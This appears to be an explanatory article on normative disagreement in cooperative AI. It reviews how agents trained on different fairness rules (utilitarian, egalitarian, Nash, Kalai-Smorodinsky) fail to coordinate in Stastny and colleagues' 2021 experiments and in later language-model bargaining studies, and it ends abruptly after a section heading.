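# Normative disagreement as a challenge for cooperative AI

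## How cooperative agents can disagree about what is fair

Cooperative AI research studies how AI systems can find and keep arrangements that benefit everyone involved. One obstacle is normative disagreement, in which separately trained agents follow inconsistent principles for dividing the gains from cooperation. Even if their developers all built them to cooperate and every agent would do better with a deal than without one, the agents can end up with nothing because their training favours different deals. Much of the field's experimental work has concerned the temptation to cheat a partner, but normative disagreement can arise even where no agent would gain by cheating.

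Suppose two companies each train an agent to negotiate a supply contract between them. The first company thinks a fair contract is the one that creates the most total value. The second thinks it is the one that gives the most to whichever side benefits less. The companies don't consult each other during training, and each agent holds out for the contract it was trained to consider fair. If those contracts differ and neither agent can compromise, the deal falls through and both companies lose, even though neither was being greedy.

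Julian Stastny, Maxime Riché and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that common methods for training cooperative agents fail in just this way. Several of the authors worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies long-term risks from AI, and one, Allan Dafoe, was at DeepMind. Two workshops at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted the paper. One was on cooperative AI (NeurIPS, *Cooperative AI Workshops*, 2021) and the other on learning among strategic actors (NeurIPS, *Learning and Decision-Making with Strategic Feedback (StratML)*).

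Four of the paper's six authors, including Stastny and Johannes Treutlein, had written down the main idea by March 2021 in a working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. The draft uses "mixed-motive coordination problems" for the games in which this disagreement occurs. It opens with a house sale that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1956. A board of directors has ordered the buyer's agent to pay $16,000 and no more, the board cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows all this. The buyer then gets that price unless the seller has made a binding commitment to $19,000. By this comparison, training commits an agent in advance, as the board's orders did, to one way of trading off its own side's interests against the other's.

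### Games with more than one way to cooperate

The paper calls the person or organisation that trains and deploys an agent its principal. The agent is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far. A pair of policies gives each player a payoff, the expected total of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. The pair is an equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only its own policy. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one player better off without making the other worse off.

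Some games have several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and players who aim at different ones reach none of them. Stastny and colleagues call these coordination problems and classify them using three small games. In each, two players choose B or S at the same time. The letters usually stand for Bach and Stravinsky, in a story about two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

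| Game | Both choose B | Both choose S | Choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

In Pure Coordination, the players may still fail to match, for instance because their communication channel is noisy, but they have no reason to disagree because all matches are equally good. In the two versions of Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to match but prefer different matches. These games are bargaining problems, meaning that the players have conflicting preferences over the Pareto-optimal equilibria.

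In the symmetric version, the obvious solution is for both players to watch the same fair coin and choose B on heads and S on tails, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, since a mismatch pays zero. If the players randomise independently instead, the equilibrium that treats them equally pays each only 1.2 (a figure the paper does not give), which is less than either would get by coordinating on the other's favourite. Because the game is symmetric, swapping the payoffs in any attainable pair gives another attainable pair, and the shared coin lets the players reach a midpoint that favours neither.

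The asymmetric version has no such midpoint, because (4,1) is available but (1,4) is not. A coin toss between (4,1) and (2,2) now yields (3, 1.5) on average. The players could still compromise on this, but it no longer stands out as the fair choice because it doesn't treat them alike. They could also defend (4,1) for its larger total or (2,2) for its equality.

Most earlier experiments on cooperation between learning agents used games modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which pose a different difficulty. In the March draft's version, two players who cooperate get −1 each, and two who defect get −2 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Each player is therefore tempted to defect, but it is clear what cooperation means, and mutual cooperation is fair by any sensible standard. If the game repeats, each player can deter the other by threatening to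 punish defection. In the asymmetric game, neither player can profit from a mismatch, so there is no cheating to deter, but it is unclear what would count as cooperation.

### Four ways to score an outcome

To make "fair" precise, Stastny and colleagues use welfare functions, formulas that score an outcome for both players together. Economists have proposed many. The paper lists four, each with a long literature behind it:

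- The utilitarian function is the sum of the two payoffs.
- The egalitarian function is the smaller of the two gains, where a gain is what a player gets beyond its payoff when bargaining fails.
- The Nash function, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the product of the two gains.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky function compares the ratio of the players' gains with the ratio of the largest gains each could hope for. The best outcome is the Pareto-optimal one where the two ratios are closest.

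In the asymmetric game, both players get 0 if they fail, so each player's gain equals their payoff. Player 1 can get at most 4 and player 2 at most 2, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky target is a payoff ratio of 2 to 1.

| Welfare function | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | Coin toss (3, 1.5) | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian (smaller gain) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | (2, 2) |
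| Nash (product) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (distance from target ratio; lower is better) | 2 | 1 | 0 | (3, 1.5) |

These are the best mixtures of B and S by their respective measures. If B comes up with probability p, the payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The sum, 4 + p, is largest when p is 1, and the smaller payoff, 2 − p, is largest when p is 0. The product, 4 + 2p − 2p², is largest when p is one half. Without a shared coin, the two pure outcomes tie under the Nash function, with a score of 4 each. Agents that meet repeatedly can get the same average payoffs as with a fair coin by alternating between B and S.

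Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where agents have trained independently according to inconsistent welfare functions. If a utilitarian agent plays the asymmetric game with an egalitarian one, one chooses B and the other S, and both get zero, the worst result by either agent's standard.

The deadlock does not depend on self-interest. Player 1 does earn more under the utilitarian rule and player 2 under the egalitarian one, and a principal may well favour the principle that benefits its own side. But if player 1 were the egalitarian and player 2 the utilitarian, each agent would insist on the outcome that is better for its counterpart. Player 1 would choose S, player 2 would choose B, and both would still get nothing.

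### Why the functions do not reduce to one

One might hope that theory could name the correct function and end the dispute. Economists have tried to narrow the field by listing properties, or axioms, that a good function ought to have. The paper considers five:

- Pareto optimality: the best-scoring outcome is Pareto-optimal.
- Impartiality: it makes no difference to the score which player is called player 1.
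- Invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one player's payoffs does not change which outcome comes out best.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether A beats B depends only on A and B, and not on what else is available.
- Resource monotonicity: improving the available payoffs does not leave a player worse off.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
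|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impartiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resource monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |

No column is all "Yes", and no other function could have all five properties. This follows from two theorems that the economist Shiran Rachmilevitch sets out in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*. Nash proved that his function is the only one with the first four properties, given that players can mix outcomes freely. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proved in 1975 that if monotonicity replaces independence, theirs is the only one. A function with all five properties would have to be identical to both, which is impossible because the two functions are different.

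In the asymmetric game, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions both select payoffs of (3, 1.5). If player 1's payoff when both choose B rises from 4 to 6, the Nash function selects (5, 1.25) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky function selects about (4.29, 1.43). Stastny and colleagues define resource monotonicity to mean that raising the payoff of any pair of policies should make no player worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function violates that definition here, because player 2's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.43. The paper's table marks the function "Yes" for resource monotonicity, which is right in a narrower sense that Rachmilevitch calls individual monotonicity. Under this condition, if player 2's best possible payoff stays the same, and player 1 can now get at least as much as before alongside any given payoff for player 2, then player 1 must not lose. The function meets this condition here, since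 player 1's payoff rises from 3 to 4.29.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky function violates independence. If we remove every agreement that gives player 1 more than 3 from the original game, the old compromise of (3, 1.5) is still available, and the Nash function still selects it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice moves to about (2.57, 1.71), because player 1's best possible payoff has fallen from 4 to 3. People disagree about whether this is a flaw. Some think an option nobody would choose should have no influence, while others think a player who gives up a great deal has a claim to something in return.

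Each function, then, has a reasonable defence and a known drawback, and two careful principals could study the same table and choose differently. In the March draft, Stastny and colleagues describe the evidence about what people actually prefer as inconclusive. In favour of the Nash function, they add that two self-interested players who take turns making offers will reach its outcome if they are patient enough. But this argument is about where bargaining leads, and a principal who cares about equality could accept it and still prefer a different function.

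### What impartiality can rule out

The theory still rules out demands that have no principled defence. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky whose two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, since player 2 does slightly better in the second. But the second has a smaller total and a wider gap, and it leaves the worse-off player with 1 instead of 10.

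No impartial function favours (1,11) over (15,10). Impartiality means that (15,10) must score the same as its mirror image, (10,15), which gives both players more than (1,11) does. So (15,10) must also score higher than (1,11). This argument assumes that the score rises when both payoffs rise, even for an outcome like (10,15) that the game does not offer. It does not directly cover the Kalai-Smorodinsky function, whose score depends on the whole set of attainable outcomes, but a direct calculation shows that this function also ranks (1,11) below (15,10).

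An agent that insists on (1,11) every time is therefore not expressing a rival view of fairness. An impartial agent could still accept (1,11) as part of a compromise. If the players share a randomising device and failure pays zero, choosing (1,11) one third of the time maximises the egalitarian function and gives each player about 10.3 on average.

The mirror-image test does not rank (4,1) against (2,2) in the asymmetric game. Swapping the payoffs in (4,1) gives (1,4), which is worse than (2,2) for player 1, and swapping the payoffs in (2,2) changes nothing. With or without the swap, neither outcome is better for both players, so impartiality rules out neither.

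The paper's claim that every impartial welfare function recommends the fair coin in symmetric games is a little too strong. In the symmetric game the payoffs sum to 5 whatever the players agree on, so the utilitarian function permits the coin without favouring it. A function that adds the squares of the payoffs is also impartial, and it gives (3,2) a score of 13 and the coin toss 12.5. Nobody seriously proposes that function as a standard of fairness, but it shows that the claim also needs the assumption that the function does not reward inequality. In any case, the paper assumes that principals are reasonable enough to accept the coin in a symmetric game, and defends this as a minimal assumption because they know the risk of insisting on anything else.

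### How payoffs compare, and how much agents disagree

Two parts of this framework are weaker than they look. The calculations below are not in the paper but use only its definitions.

Multiplying player 2's payoffs in the asymmetric game by four is equivalent to measuring them in a smaller unit. It doesn't change how either player should act, because the equilibria and each player's favourite stay the same. The payoffs are now (4,4) if both players choose B and (2,8) if both choose S. The utilitarian function selects S, where the payoffs sum to 10 rather than 8, and the egalitarian function selects B, where the smaller payoff is 4 rather than 2. Both selections are the reverse of what they were before the change. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions still select the coin toss, as the invariance axiom requires.

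Multiplying by two instead gives (4,2) and (2,4). This game is symmetric, and all four functions can accept the coin toss at (3,3), so the choice of units has removed the dispute. More generally, a suitable rescaling makes the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash choices coincide, a result of John Harsanyi's that Rachmilevitch (2012) uses in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

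The terms "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" do not define a specific norm until someone decides how to compare a unit of one player's payoff with a unit of the other's. Two companies could both instruct their agents to maximise the sum of payoffs, weigh player 2's gains differently, and still deadlock. In some commercial settings, money provides a common scale. Rachmilevitch notes that comparison makes most sense when the parties are dividing a resource and payoffs stand for what each would pay for a share. Negotiations over climate policy or security have no such common scale. The Nash function would avoid the problem, but a principal who cares about totals or equality has no reason to accept a function that ignores comparisons between people.

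The other weak point is how to measure the size of a disagreement. Stastny and colleagues say that disagreement comes in degrees, and give as an example of a measure the highest attainable sum minus the highest attainable minimum. In the asymmetric game that is 5 − 2 = 3. In a game with a single best outcome of (3,3), which every function favours, the highest sum is 6 and the highest minimum is 3, so the measure is again 3, although there is nothing to disagree about. Even in Pure Coordination it is 1, because the measure mostly reflects the fact that a sum of two positive numbers is larger than either of them.

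A better measure would be how far each welfare function falls below its maximum when the other is maximized. In the asymmetric game, settling on (2,2) lowers utilitarian welfare from its maximum of 5 to 4, and settling on (4,1) lowers egalitarian welfare from its maximum of 2 to 1. In the (3,3) game both losses are zero, as they should be. The paper mentions its own measure only in passing, and its training experiments score cooperation with a different formula, so the flaw does not affect them.

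## What happened when separately trained agents met

To test their argument, Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents in many separate runs, then swapped partners between runs. In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with. In cross-play, it plays with an agent from a different run. Cross-play better models two companies that deploy their agents without consulting each other, because an agent can do well in self-play just by learning its partner's habits.

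The two training methods, LOLA and amTFT, had both previously produced cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In amTFT, but not in LOLA, the developer tells the agent which outcomes are good.

### Two ways to train a cooperative agent

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy in whatever direction would raise its own payoff if the other player's policy stayed as it is. But the other player is learning too, and its next adjustment depends partly on what the learner does now. LOLA adds this effect to the calculation:

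θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here θ₁ stands for the numbers that define player 1's policy, V₁ and V₂ are the two players' payoffs, and δ and η are step sizes. ∇₁ and ∇₂ denote how a payoff changes as player 1's or player 2's policy changes. The term δ ∇₁V₁ is the ordinary adjustment. The last term combines how much player 1 would gain from a shift in player 2's policy with how far player 1 can cause that shift by changing its own policy.

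In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting brings an immediate gain but teaches the other player to defect, and LOLA takes the later loss into account. Agents that learn this way tend towards something like tit-for-tat, cooperating with cooperators and punishing defectors. A LOLA agent pursues its own payoff and has no welfare function. The cooperative outcome it settles on can vary from one training run to the next.

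The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, comes from a 2017 paper by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. Their version always maximised the sum of payoffs. Stastny and colleagues let the developer supply any welfare function w, and call the result amTFT(w). It works as follows:

1. Train a pair of cooperative policies that maximise w.
2. Train a punishing policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a selfish policy here, while Stastny and colleagues used one that pushes the other player's reward as low as possible.
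3. During play, compare the reward the other player got from its actual move with what it would have got from the cooperative move. Add the difference to a running tally.
4. When the tally gets too high, switch to the punishing policy for a while. The agent simulates the game 20 steps ahead to decide how long the punishment should last.

The experiments used two welfare functions, the utilitarian sum and an "inequity-averse" function that subtracts from that sum a penalty of β times the gap between the players' recent rewards. In a single round of the asymmetric game, (4,1) scores 5 − 3β and (2,2) scores 4, so any β above one third favours (2,2), as the egalitarian function does. In the March draft, Stastny and colleagues say they picked these two functions largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them directly.

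### Four games and a common score

Two of the four test environments were social dilemmas, in which it is clear what cooperation means:

- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.** The players repeat the ordinary game and can respond to what happened before.
- **Coin Game.** A red and a blue player move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Both do best if each collects only its own colour, though each is tempted to take everything.

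The other two, which the paper introduced, were asymmetric bargaining problems:

- **Iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky.** The players repeat the game with outcomes (4,1) and (2,2).
- **Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game.** Two coins appear at once. The players can take the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, while the Disagreement coin is available only to the player of its colour. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the largest total but benefits one player more. A fairness rule that cares about the gap therefore lets the worse-off player take a Disagreement coin now and then without punishment.

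The second coin game is also a social dilemma, because a player can gain by taking Disagreement coins that it would not be entitled to under any fairness rule.

Payoffs in the four games have different scales, and scoring every outcome by one welfare function would favour one side of the dispute. Stastny and colleagues therefore score each outcome by every welfare function in the experiment, from 0 (cooperation has failed) to 1 (the best that function can reach), and keep the highest score. Suppose the functions are the sum of the payoffs and the smaller payoff, and two agents in the asymmetric game alternate between B and S, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. The sum is 4.5 out of a possible 5, which scores 0.9, and the smaller payoff is 1.5 out of a possible 2, which scores 0.75. The normalised score is the higher of the two, 0.9.

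Both (4,1) and (2,2) score 1, and constant mismatching scores 0. Alternation scores below 1 only because the set leaves out the Nash function, which ranks alternation highest. The score is a reasonable test of whether agents avoided very bad outcomes, but a poor guide to which compromise is better.

### What the agents did

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly in cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and sharply when the functions differed.

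The March draft gives payoffs for the asymmetric game, averaged over 40 training runs, but not how often the players matched. That rate can be calculated from the payoffs, because player 1's payoff plus twice player 2's is 6 whenever both choose B or both choose S, and 0 whenever they don't match. The last column of the table gives the calculated rate.

| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play | Rounds matched in cross-play |
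|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | (2.69, 1.34) | (1.30, 0.70) | 45% |
| amTFT, both utilitarian | (3.97, 1.01) | (3.87, 0.97) | 97% |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse | (2.00, 2.00) | (2.00, 2.00) | 100% |
| amTFT, one of each | not applicable | (0.00, 0.00) | 0% |

LOLA agents matched in about 90% of rounds with the partners they had trained with, but in only 45% with agents trained separately. Two players who each chose by coin toss would match half the time, with average payoffs of (1.5, 0.75). So agents that had learned to cooperate did slightly worse with a new partner than if both had chosen at random.

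The draft attributes this to the patterns the policies learned in training. The LOLA policies could see only the previous round, so most pairs settled on always choosing B, always choosing S, or alternating. If each policy also punishes departures from its own pattern, it will punish a separately trained partner that learned a different one.

The amTFT agents cooperated without difficulty with separately trained agents that had the same welfare function. When the welfare functions differed, the agents completely failed to cooperate, regardless of which player had which function.

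Results varied more in the bargaining Coin Game. Pairs of amTFT agents scored 0.82 in cross-play when both were utilitarian and 0.95 when both were inequity-averse. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 with the welfare functions assigned one way and 0.92 with them reversed. Stastny and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the design of the game suggests a reason. An inequity-averse agent on the worse-off side takes Disagreement coins that its utilitarian partner does not allow. A utilitarian agent on that side never takes the coins its inequity-averse partner would allow, so no conflict arises. Unlike in the smaller game, an agent loses little by leaving a concession unused, so different norms do harm only when one side claims more than the other permits.

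### Stuck, or at war

Cooperation broke down for a different reason in each bargaining game. In the repeated asymmetric game, an amTFT agent has no way to respond to a partner with another norm. A utilitarian player 1 keeps choosing B while its partner keeps choosing S. The partner earns 0 instead of the 1 it would get from B, so player 1's tally of its partner's gains from deviating never rises. Player 1 correctly finds that its partner isn't cheating, but keeps choosing B forever because it has no other cooperative policy to try.

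In the bargaining Coin Game, the agent does respond, but it mistakes an attempt at fairness for cheating and punishes it. A partner that takes a Disagreement coin gets more than it would have from the utilitarian policy's move, so the tally goes up. Players can punish by hanging back so that nobody collects any coin, which reduces both players' payoffs to 0. This failure may be the more worrying of the two in practice, because the mechanism that protects an agent from cheats also makes it punish a partner that is trying to be fair. An agent less ready to punish would do less damage but would be easier to cheat.

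### How much weight the results can bear

The setup nearly guaranteed the amTFT result in the asymmetric game. The developers trained one agent to play B and the other to play S, and gave neither an alternative, so the agents played B and S when they met. The result clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often real systems would end up in that position.

The LOLA result is more informative because the agents became incompatible even though nobody chose a norm for them. But it is weaker evidence about fairness in particular. Stastny and colleagues note that unmodified LOLA would also fail in the symmetric version of the game, where the principals have an obvious compromise. LOLA agents can fail to cooperate just because separate training runs produce different behavior, without any difference in principle.

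LOLA agents have no stated welfare function, so the authors grouped them after training by the function their outcomes came closest to. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all of them leaned egalitarian. To allow a comparison, the authors labelled the ones slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", and found little extra failure when agents from the two groups were paired. This comparison provides almost no evidence about agents whose norms differ substantially.

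The authors excluded some runs from the results. In the asymmetric game, they discarded runs in which amTFT agents trained on the utilitarian function settled on the egalitarian outcome. Including these runs would have made the contrast between mixed and same-function pairs less stark, because some mixed pairs would have matched and some same-function pairs would have clashed. The discarded runs also show that the choice of welfare function did not reliably determine which norm an agent learned. In the bargaining Coin Game, the authors dropped LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins, an exclusion that is easier to defend. They tuned the training settings for the best results in self-play, which could favour agents that fit their own partners too closely.

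Finally, the setting was very small, with two players, two welfare functions and no communication. The amTFT agents knew each other's rewards exactly in training and in play, and the version of LOLA used in the repeated matrix games needed to know them during training. Real negotiators often hide what a deal is worth to them, so the experiments were unrealistically easy in that respect. The lack of communication made them harder than most negotiations between today's AI systems, which can discuss a deal before committing to it.

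### Whether today's systems have different norms

This matters outside the laboratory only if independently built systems differ in what they treat as fair, and research on learning agents gives one reason to expect that they will. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained agents in versions of the Coin Game and Harvest. In Harvest, ten agents share a slowly regrowing supply of apples and can "zap" each other out of play for 25 steps. In one version, half the agents earned 1.5 per apple and the other half 0.5.

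Two existing training methods that penalise inequality dealt badly with this difference. Under one, the low earners in Harvest stopped moving. Under the other, they singled out the high earners for zapping because that narrowed the gap. Demir and colleagues instead measured each agent's reward relative to the lowest and highest rewards it had received. They also used heavier social penalties for advantaged agents and added a way to share information locally. Together, these changes led to faster and fuller cooperation.

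The study's agents were all trained together, so it has no cross-play, but it shows how a technical choice can create a normative disagreement. The inequity-averse function in the 2021 experiments compares raw rewards, as the older methods do, and selects (2, 2) in the asymmetric game if β is large enough. If we measure each player's payoff as a share of its best possible payoff, the equal outcome is (3, 1.5), the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice, where both get 75%. So two developers could both say they penalise inequality and still deploy agents that disagree.

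Language models differ greatly in how they play games, though mostly in ways that have little to do with fairness. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. Average cooperation in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two models faced different sets of opponents, so these averages are not fully comparable, but the gap remains in rounds after the opponent had cooperated (2.1% against 92.8%). Cooperation also changed between versions, rising from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

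This variation is in the willingness to cooperate at all. Bargaining games test normative disagreement more directly, and the models behaved more alike in them. In one, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. When models played each other, average demands ranged only from 32% to 51%, and a model's cooperation rate did not predict its demand. With these averages, two models would more often leave tokens unclaimed than deadlock. But splitting 100 tokens is a symmetric problem with an obvious answer, so different views of fairness are unlikely to show up in it.

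Models may share a norm only as long as the parties are alike. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports experiments in which copies of Google's Gemini Pro played repeated games about market output and network capacity. In one symmetric market game, two copies cut their output from 5 units to 3.75 over five rounds, raising each one's profit per round from 25 to about 28. The agents appealed to fairness in their written reasoning and tended to assume that the other agent's payoffs resembled their own. A small difference in how much they valued the good changed little, but with a large difference they abruptly went back to selfish play. The prompts encouraged cooperation, so the result may not carry over to other instructions, but it suggests that asymmetry can be a problem even between copies of one model.

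Models and people also seem to bargain by different norms. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then ran the same games with groups of language models from 2024. In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the possible gains and OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 62%. But people tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more, sometimes five for one. The researchers never mixed people and models in a group, so we don't know what would happen if they bargained with each other.

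#### Pairing models from different developers

The most direct test is to have models from different developers interact. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) did this in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. Two agents drew on a common stock of resources to complete private projects. They could exchange up to five messages each before buying, and if their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing that round. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each, varying how far the agents' goals conflicted. The table shows the share of the best possible joint reward that each pair earned.

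| Pair | Strongly conflicting goals | Fully compatible goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 68.2% | 94.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 with itself | 56.8% | 76.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 Mini | 79.8% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Qwen 3.5 | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 85.1% |

Under strong conflict, mixed pairs did as well as or better than either model paired with a copy of itself, the opposite of the 2021 pattern. The best mixed pair, Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini, did better because it overdrew the stock less often. It did so in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% for two copies of Sonnet and 22.7% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The mixed pair found the best joint plan no more often than two copies of GPT-5 Mini did.

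This is good news about models from different developers, but only weak evidence against normative disagreement. Yao and colleagues built their scenarios so that both agents had the same best possible reward and the best joint plan could favour either one. The game is therefore close to symmetric, which leaves little room for fairness rules to conflict. The agents could also talk, which in self-play under strong conflict raised the joint reward from 18.0% of the maximum to 63.2%. The models also already shared something like a norm, since one common failure was to fall back on equal splits when an uneven plan would have given a higher total reward.

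Similar models seem to have an advantage when they can't talk to each other. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from the same family, such as successive versions of Meta's Llama, coordinated better on tasks that required them to match without communicating. Affonso also paired 16 mostly cheaper models with one another and found that most cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves. Where cooperation fell, much of the drop came from pairing cooperative models with ones that defect, which is a different problem from disagreeing about what is fair. The study's nine stronger models played only against scripted strategies.

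None of these studies has models from different developers play a bargaining game like the one with outcomes (4,1) and (2,2), where one deal gives the larger total and the other gives an equal split. Affonso's version of Bach or Stravinsky pays (10,7) or (7,10), so the players can settle it by taking turns. An asymmetric version, played both with and without conversation, would be an inexpensive test of whether today's models have the kind of disagreement that researchers built into the 2021 experiments by hand.

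## Agents that can switch norms, and what flexibility costs

An amTFT(w) agent has only one way to cooperate, so Stastny and colleagues propose giving each agent several norms and a procedure for switching between them. This prevents most of the failures in their experiments, but an agent that readily switches to its counterpart's preferred norm also rewards the counterpart for insisting on it.

### Norms and norm-adaptive policies

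A norm says which behaviour is acceptable and what happens to someone who breaks the rule. The paper's formal version for two players has the same ingredients:

N = (Π₁ᴺ, Π₂ᴺ, p₁, p₂, Π₁ᵖ, Π₂ᵖ)

- Π₁ᴺ and Π₂ᴺ are the policies that comply with the norm, one set for each player.
- p₁ and p₂ are the players' tests for deviation. Each takes the history h of what that player has observed and returns True if there has been a deviation that calls for punishment, and False otherwise.
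- Π₁ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are the punishment policies.

Player i's policy is compatible with the norm if it acts like a policy from Πᵢᴺ whenever pᵢ(h) is False, and like one from Πᵢᵖ whenever pᵢ(h) is True.

In the repeated game with outcomes (4,1) and (2,2), one norm is "always play B". A player who follows it keeps playing B after a deviation, which is punishment enough because the deviator gets nothing from a mismatch. "Always play S" works the same way. The utilitarian welfare function selects "always play B", and the egalitarian one selects "always play S". The definition doesn't mention welfare functions, because agents can also disagree about other things, such as what it is reasonable to believe about a counterpart's private information.

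A policy is norm-adaptive if there is a set of at least two norms, and a function Nᵢ that assigns one of them to every possible history, such that after every history h the policy acts as some policy compatible with Nᵢ(h) would. Nᵢ must assign each norm in the set to at least one history.

This definition is very broad. In the asymmetric game, any policy that plays B after some histories and S after all the others satisfies it, since we can assign "always play B" to the first group of histories and "always play S" to the second. Even an agent that ignores its partner and alternates between B and S qualifies. How well a norm-adaptive agent settles disagreements depends on when it switches.

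### How amTFT(W) decides when to switch

The paper's example of a norm-adaptive policy is amTFT(W), where W is a set of welfare functions instead of a single one. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with one function from W, chosen at random or in order of preference.
2. If the other player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from W.
3. If the other player is defecting, the agent punishes it, as in the original algorithm.

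The agent checks for disagreement before it checks for defection. So in the bargaining Coin Game, an agent with both welfare functions in its set can recognise that its partner is following an inequity-averse norm, and draw again from that set instead of punishing the partner.

The randomness in step 2 also helps the agents coordinate. If two agents started on B and S and each always switched to the other's norm, they would swap norms every round and never match. If both instead choose again at random, with equal probabilities, after each mismatch, they have an even chance of matching each time. Starting from random choices, they mismatch for one round on average before settling (a calculation not in the paper). They are equally likely to settle on (4,1) or (2,2), so their payoffs after settling average (3, 1.5).

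All this assumes that the other player's norm is in the set. If it isn't, the agent has no policy that fits, and the earlier failures can return. In the Coin Game, the agent may again mistake an unfamiliar norm for cheating and punish the other player.

In the matrix game, an agent that can switch between the wrong set of functions can do worse than one that can't switch. Suppose the partner follows the Nash function by alternating between B and S, while the agent knows only the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions. An agent that always played B would match half the time. An agent that redraws after every mismatch would match only a third of the time, because it keeps its choice after a match while its partner switches.

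The developer could add more functions to the set, but then the agent might take longer to find one its partner accepts. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the functions the partner is more likely to use. They also acknowledge that a fixed list and a hard-coded switching rule are a crude design, meant only to illustrate the benefit of flexibility.

The list does limit how much a selfish partner can exploit the agent. The partner can avoid punishment by imitating any norm in W, but it can't get more than that norm would give it. In the game with outcomes (15,10) and (1,11), a developer who lists only impartial functions ensures that the agent never accepts (1,11) as a permanent arrangement.

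### What flexibility achieved

In the matrix game, Stastny and colleagues paired agents with different sets of welfare functions. Coordination failed only when the two sets had no function in common, so one flexible agent was enough to prevent this failure. With equal-probability redraws, pairs that shared a function got close to the best attainable payoffs.

The results in the bargaining Coin Game were less even. The table gives the normalised cross-play score, from 0 to 1, for every combination of sets.

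| Player 1's set | Player 2: utilitarian | Player 2: inequity-averse | Player 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The serious failure occurs when a utilitarian player 1 meets an inequity-averse player 2, which scores 0.12. Making player 2 flexible raises the score to 0.69, and making player 1 flexible raises it to 0.91. With the fixed norms reversed, the score was already 0.92, so flexibility could improve it only slightly.

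Stastny and colleagues don't explain why it matters so much which player is flexible. A likely reason is that in the failing pair, player 1 punishes its partner for taking Disagreement coins. A flexible player 1 can recognise the other norm and refrain from punishing. A flexible player 2 still takes some Disagreement coins while trying out the inequity-averse function, and its rigid partner punishes it before it changes course. If this is right, flexibility helps most in the agent that would otherwise retaliate.

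### The price of accepting either norm

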